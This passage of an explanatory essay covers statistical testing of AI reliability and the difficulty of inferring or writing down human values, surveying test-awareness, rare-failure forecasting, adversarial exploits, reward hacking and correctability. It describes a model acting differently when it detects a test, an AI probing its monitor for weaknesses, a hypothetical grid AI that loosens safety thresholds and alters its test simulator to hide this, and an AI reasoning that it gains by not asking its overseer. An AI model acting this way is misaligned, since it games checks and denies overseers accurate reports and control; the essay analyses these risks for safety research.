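Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found that their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the tests could detect a failure. They also denied having set a single numerical limit for all software, an idea they called absurd. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful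 case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The nuclear approach seems the most useful for AI. If a model has a simple, separate safeguard, preferably one with a proof of safety, testing doesn't have to establish one-in-a-billion reliability for the model itself.

### When 3,000 tests are worth 33

The 3/n bound relies on several assumptions that language models can easily break. Zhao (2026) discusses most of them in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

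The trials have to be independent. Suppose a test's 3,000 questions are 100 questions with 30 wordings each. If the model gets all wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Testers often choose hard or suspicious cases, which helps them find faults, but they learn little about how often those faults matter. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period. Different users also encounter different faults. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its reliability for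 a particular person depends on which kind of question that person asks.

A person or a program has to judge each answer, and if the judge overlooks half of the failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the judge overlooks every failure of a certain kind, more tests won't reveal those failures. The result also applies only to the version the developers tested. New instructions or tools can change a model's behavior even if its weights stay the same.

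The last assumption is that being tested doesn't change how the system behaves. Flight software behaves the same way in a laboratory as in the air if it gets the same inputs, but a language model can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

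Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test. If it recognized 98.9% of 3,000 tests, only 33 would provide evidence about its behavior in real use, and the bound would be about 9%. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. But in safety tests designed to provoke misbehavior, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

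### Forecasting failures from small samples

One remedy is to make the tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. GPT-5.2 took these simulated conversations for tests about as often as it took real conversations for tests.

The resulting forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, although they did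 better on most of the behaviors that had changed substantially. The method cannot reliably forecast very rare failures, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that the sample doesn't contain. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, however small, and look at how the highest probability rises as they add queries. With invented numbers, it works like this:

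1. The riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of e^−16, or about 1 in 9 million.
2. The riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of e^−8, or about 1 in 3,000. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent.
3. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of e^−4, about 1 in 55, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of e^−2, about 1 in 7.

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably have seen nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Their forecasts of the highest risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. The method also relies on future queries resembling the test queries, so it doesn't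 cover attackers who adapt.

Even for a single query, one answer can be misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them on a single try, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the number of tries needed, they sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

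They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the risk went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a very poor guide to the risk for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to reach rare behavior in stages. To study excessively long answers, for example, one could keep the prompts that produce the longest 10% of answers, generate variations of those prompts, and repeat. Three such stages lead to behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts were artificial, and the paper warns that its figures don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

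### When someone searches for the bad input

All of these methods estimate an average over some distribution of inputs. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. An ordinary user will almost never type it, so for ordinary use the failure is statistically negligible in Suzuki and colleagues' sense. But an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time and post it online. The risk from attackers therefore depends on whether such a prompt exists and how hard it is to find, rather than on how common such prompts are. Worst-case theorems address whether one exists, so they are more relevant to attacks than to ordinary use, although they often leave open how hard the search would be.

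Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem in 2021 that helps explain why tiny changes to an input can fool neural networks. A network needs roughly n parameters to memorize n examples. To fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, it needs roughly n × d parameters, where d is the number of values that describe each input. If it has only k parameters, its steepest slope is at least about

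√(nd/k)

With a million examples of 1,000 values each, a network would need about a billion parameters to be smooth. One with 10 million parameters would have a slope of at least about 10 somewhere, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes that the inputs vary in all 1,000 dimensions and that the data contains some noise, which the network partly memorizes. It gives a minimum size for a robust network but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust.

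Even great skill doesn't guarantee safety. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. After practicing against a fixed copy of KataGo, their program won more than 97% of its games against it, even though ordinary amateurs could beat their program. It let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had built. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

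Someone who had watched KataGo win 3,000 games against amateurs would have put its chance of losing the next one below 1 in 1,000. That estimate would have been right for any amateur who didn't know the trick for beating it.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three repairs: this one, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults in it that no efficient test will detect.

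People might find a weakness like KataGo's in a dangerous AI and use it to stop the AI. But the monitors that watch AI systems are often neural networks too, and an AI that can try out actions on its monitor as often as it likes can search for weaknesses in it, as KataGo's attacker did. Overseers can make this search much harder by hiding the monitor's verdicts from the AI.

### Licensed drivers

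People also get licenses and jobs based on limited evidence. If a driving test involves 300 decisions, a perfect score bounds the rate of serious mistakes at only 1%. Zhao compares testing for faults to driving practice, where the instructor repeats the difficult maneuvers, and testing for reliability to the driving exam. But the exam is not a random sample of everyday driving, and the candidate knows the examiner is watching. Employers rely on a few interviews, and dishonest applicants sometimes fool them.

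We accept this partly because we know so much before the test begins. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and we know how often they crash. A new driver is a lot like them and doesn't want to get hurt. Littlewood and Strigini allow this kind of argument from a known population, but only when the new case closely resembles the old ones. A new AI model may differ from earlier models in ways nobody has measured.

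### A million copies

A surgeon with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error per operation would probably never make one, because even 10,000 operations carry a total risk of only 1%. A model with the same error rate and a million uses a day would make at least one such error on about 63% of days. A large enough workforce of surgeons would make as many errors, but different ones. Copies of a model share their weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a way to fool one copy can fool all of them on the same day.

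Ordinary software has failed this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept their downtime to three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. AT&T's long-distance switches all ran the same software, and a fault in it made them disable one another for about nine hours.

A second opinion from another copy is also worth little. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each make one error in a million runs, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing can't easily rule out shared errors,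 either. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Different AI models that learned from much the same data could also fail together.

Copying also has advantages. An examiner has to test every driver separately, but 3 million trials of a model count for all its copies, and the developer can correct them all at once. If a million copies each do 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, their combined record supports a bound of one in a billion on the rate of serious failures per task, which would have been very hard to establish before release. But that record covers only the kinds of situation that have come up. If an AI would misbehave only when it had a real chance to escape its overseers' control, billions of uses without such a chance would not test for that behavior.

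## Can human values be inferred or written down as a goal?

Testers can count an AI's failures only if they know what a failure is. For an insulin pump this is fairly clear, but for an AI with broad powers it depends on what people want. Developers could have the AI work out people's goals from their behavior, or write a goal down. Theorems show that behavior doesn't reveal what someone wants without extra assumptions, and that an AI can do damage by pursuing a written goal that is only nearly right.

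### Good planners and bad planners

What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

p(R) = π

Here R is the person's reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into choices. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation, and it is the only one of the three that an observer sees.

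Suppose Maria always chooses soup if she can, salad if there is no soup, and cake only when there is nothing else. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Soup | Salad | Cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 3 | 2 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest number |
| Perfectly bad planner | −3 | −2 | −1 | Takes the option with the lowest number |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants |

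All three explanations predict the same choice from every menu, so watching Maria choose more lunches won't show which is right. But an AI with the goal of buying Maria her favorite lunch would buy soup if it relied on the first explanation and cake if it relied on the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy, which is enough to prove the theorem. They assume that the AI already knows the policy perfectly, so the problem isn't a lack of data. Such an AI could predict everything Maria does without knowing whether she enjoys any of it.

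Caution helps only up to a point. Suppose the AI must choose between two options, one worth 1 to Maria and the other −1, and it can't tell which is which. If it picks one, the result could be 2 points worse than the right choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever the AI does, under some possible goal it will lose at least half of the maximum it could lose.

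### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any set of data. Scientists usually prefer the simplest, which is also the usual way to get around the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one.

The perfectly bad planner is about as simple as the perfect one. Its program finds the lowest number instead of the highest, and the signs in its table of preferences are reversed, but neither change makes the program noticeably longer.

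The explanation that Maria acts purely from habit and wants nothing is also about as simple as an explanation can be. Any program that contains her wants and her planner can compute her behavior, so the shortest program for her behavior alone can't be much longer than the shortest full explanation. Specifying that she wants nothing adds almost no code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider sensible is longer than these, mainly because human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to treat this effect as a mistake while treating a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference.

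The conjecture may be wrong. The shortest program for Maria's behavior might work by representing what she wants and how she plans, since her wants and planning are roughly what produced the behavior. The creature-of-habit explanation would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because it would have to contain the same program and more. Similarly, a law that just lists every event would "explain" the whole history of the universe, but few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. This objection doesn't rule out the perfectly bad planner, however, which is as simple as the sensible explanation even if the conjecture is false.

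### How people manage

We can rule out the perfectly bad planner by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Milder cases are harder to settle. A man who keeps smoking may enjoy it, or he may want to quit and lack the willpower. We could ask him, but his answer is also behavior that we have to interpret. He might want to please his doctor and say he wants to quit when he doesn't.

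The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The agreement is far from complete. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which gamble was the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

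So the theorem shows that an AI needs assumptions like ours to work out what someone wants. The AI could get those assumptions from us, so the theorem doesn't show that it must be worse at this than people are.

### Do language models share our assumptions?

Human writing is full of judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on it might pick up the assumptions behind those judgments. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). In one test, they showed a model which set of objects a person had chosen and asked it to infer what that person liked. Across 47 such cases, the inferences of GPT-4o, then a leading model, correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences.

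In the other test, models predicted which of two gambles people would choose. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions greatly overestimated how rational people are. People make the same mistake about one another, which helps explain why the two sets of inferences matched so well. The model seems to have learned people's assumptions about one another, including the false assumption that they choose so rationally.

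Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models and found that more advanced ones answer questions about preferences more as people do, but often give the rational answer instead on questions about beliefs. These experiments examined the models' own choices, and inferring someone else's wishes from raw behavior is still hard. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified only about 63% of people's preferences between options and 52% of their preferences about the order of steps, such as going to the sink before using a knife.

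The assumptions also vary from model to model. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The reward models' values differed in ways that came from the underlying language models, and the differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of rating data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, since ratings are behavior and don't fully determine values, so something else has to determine the rest. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with data from the World Values Survey and finds that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized set of values, while people's values vary much more.

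The evidence suggests that models acquire many of our assumptions, though imperfectly. But a model that can infer what people want won't necessarily act on it.

### Leaving something out

If developers write the goal down, they will probably leave something out, because they forget it or can't measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such omissions cause harm. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four numbers. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention.

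Suppose the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement quality. With invented starting values, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, this is what happens:

| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximizes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

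The system helps at first because revenue and quality had been neglected. After the second row it does harm, even though its own measure keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this always happens under these conditions:

- The measure leaves out at least one thing that people value, and nobody ever changes it.
- The things people value compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, getting more of one means having less of another.
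- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is typical when each further gain is worth less or costs more than the one before.
- Something the measure leaves out can fall very low.
- The AI keeps going until its measure is as high as possible.

The true value then ends up below any given level, however terrible, if the omitted thing can fall far enough. In the table the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The harm therefore depends on what the designers left out, and could range from slight if they forgot the color of the buttons to total if they forgot that people need to breathe. The theorem also doesn't apply if the AI's work doesn't compete with the omitted thing. For example, a chess program confined to one laptop won't use up the world's clean air.

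### Goals that are nearly right

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a substitute goal, or proxy, is completely safe to pursue. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy score but lowers the score on the true goal.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. The points the owner actually gives the robot are a proxy for that value. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more points for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner. If the owner gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the proxy is safe, because whenever cleaning one set of rooms earns more proxy points than cleaning another, it is worth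 at least as much to the owner.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The average proxy score is 0.9 and the average true value is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day and never the kitchen, the proxy score rises to 1 but the true value falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If all randomized policies are available, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. The policies can be pictured as points on a map, and the two goals as tilted planes above it. Unless the planes tilt in exactly the same direction, some step on the map goes uphill on the proxy and downhill on the true goal. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the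 proxy doesn't help, because there is still room to take a small step of this kind.

If the robot has only a finite list of policies, there may be no policy in the bad direction, and safe proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the minor correction that this exception fails when all the policies lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any nontrivial proxy either agrees with the true goal or reverses it.

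The definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if the robot could lose a thousandth of a point of true value, or if its only flaw is that it fails to reward some excellent behavior the robot would never have found. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments with hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, in which hacking means doing worse than some ordinary starting behavior, such as typical human driving. A proxy can be hackable under the strict definition without leading to hacking under this one.

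### Many people, one goal

Even if each person's values were clear, people disagree. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
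- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that training on human ratings is a kind of voting, and that the standard method corresponds to the Borda count. With three options, this rule gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two others prefer B to C and C to A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If C had never been an option, A would have beaten B by three votes to two, so the Borda count violates Arrow's second condition.

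Arrow's conditions fit this kind of training fairly well, because there are usually many possible answers and a reward model ranks them all by giving each a score. The fit is looser in that raters compare only a few pairs of answers, and their opinions on some questions may follow a pattern that makes majority voting consistent. The theorem also leaves out how strongly people feel. Developers could ask about this, but one person's strength of feeling is hard to compare with another's.

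It is hard to see how Arrow's theorem would lead to a catastrophe. The Borda count meets the first condition, so it won't favor an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. The theorem also applies to elections and committees, and people live with the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the raters may be contractors who don't represent the public. That problem is unrelated to Arrow's theorem, and a broader choice of raters would reduce it.

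### Why capability makes a bad goal worse

People pursue bad measures of success too. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. Such schemes usually do limited damage, partly because people have limited power to carry them out.

A limit on an AI's ability, such as a tendency to make mistakes, tends to hold back whatever it is doing, including harm. A flaw in its goal can instead do more harm the more the AI optimizes. Suppose a program grades essays out of 100, but one essay in a million triggers a bug and scores 1,000. An AI that writes 100 essays and submits the highest-scoring one will almost certainly submit a good essay. An AI that writes 10 million will almost certainly submit one that triggers the bug. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization keeps helping if very large errors in the measure are rare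 enough compared with real differences in quality, but becomes useless and then harmful if such errors are more common.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider goals that score only outcomes and not how the AI reached them. In their model, catastrophe comes from the AI's competence. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They also imagine an AI that maintains a power grid's software and has the goal of reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

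Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. In the simplest case, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, and we want the AI to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is much less than the text that language models train on. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive, perhaps millions of terabytes, but it is that large only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about as much information as describing it completely.

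The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. People generalize much better than this. Someone who knows that one blackout is bad will expect the next to be bad too. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but argue that the grouping wouldn't help much if similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The crux seems to be how well an AI generalizes about human values, which is a question for experiments.

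### Stopping early

An AI that stopped optimizing at the second row of the recommendation table would do only good. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization is better than none, even if the goal contains very little information about what people want. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". But the law doesn't specify where to stop, and the system's own measure doesn't show when the true value has peaked.

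A proposed system called a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions a person might take, instead of taking the best action it can find. If a person acting normally would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most 100 times as often, or one time in 10,000. But it gives up most of what a superhuman planner could achieve, so a company may be reluctant to use one if its rivals don't.

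Developers could also train an AI to imitate what people do instead of scoring outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover imitation goals, but they note that superintelligence is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do.

### Staying unsure

An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to us and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it asks a person who always approves good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value is 6.

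This works only while the AI trusts the person's judgment. If the person is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so an AI that puts e above 40% expects to do better by not asking. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here, because someone who reaches for the off switch may dislike the plan or may have misunderstood it, and the AI can't tell which without an assumption about how well people plan. The AI also loses its reason to ask once it is certain of the goal, even if it has the wrong one.

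### Correcting the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that nobody changes the measure. They also prove that the AI can keep making things better if people update the measure regularly. At each update, people should include the things where a small increase would currently help most relative to the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, that means including revenue and quality until all four numbers reach 5, and then telling the system to stop.

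The guarantee requires that the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the goal, and that it doesn't waste resources, for example by destroying a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. People also have to know how things are going, including whatever they left out of the measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a related theorem that repairing a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in the less strict sense of doing worse than the starting behavior.

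Faster and more capable AI makes all of these requirements harder to meet. An AI that changes the world in an hour needs more frequent correction than one that takes a year, and an AI that pursues a high score on its current measure has an incentive to prevent people from changing that measure. The operators of the power grid could easily restore the safety thresholds if they knew the thresholds had been changed, but the AI has altered the simulator, so they see only that the tests still pass.
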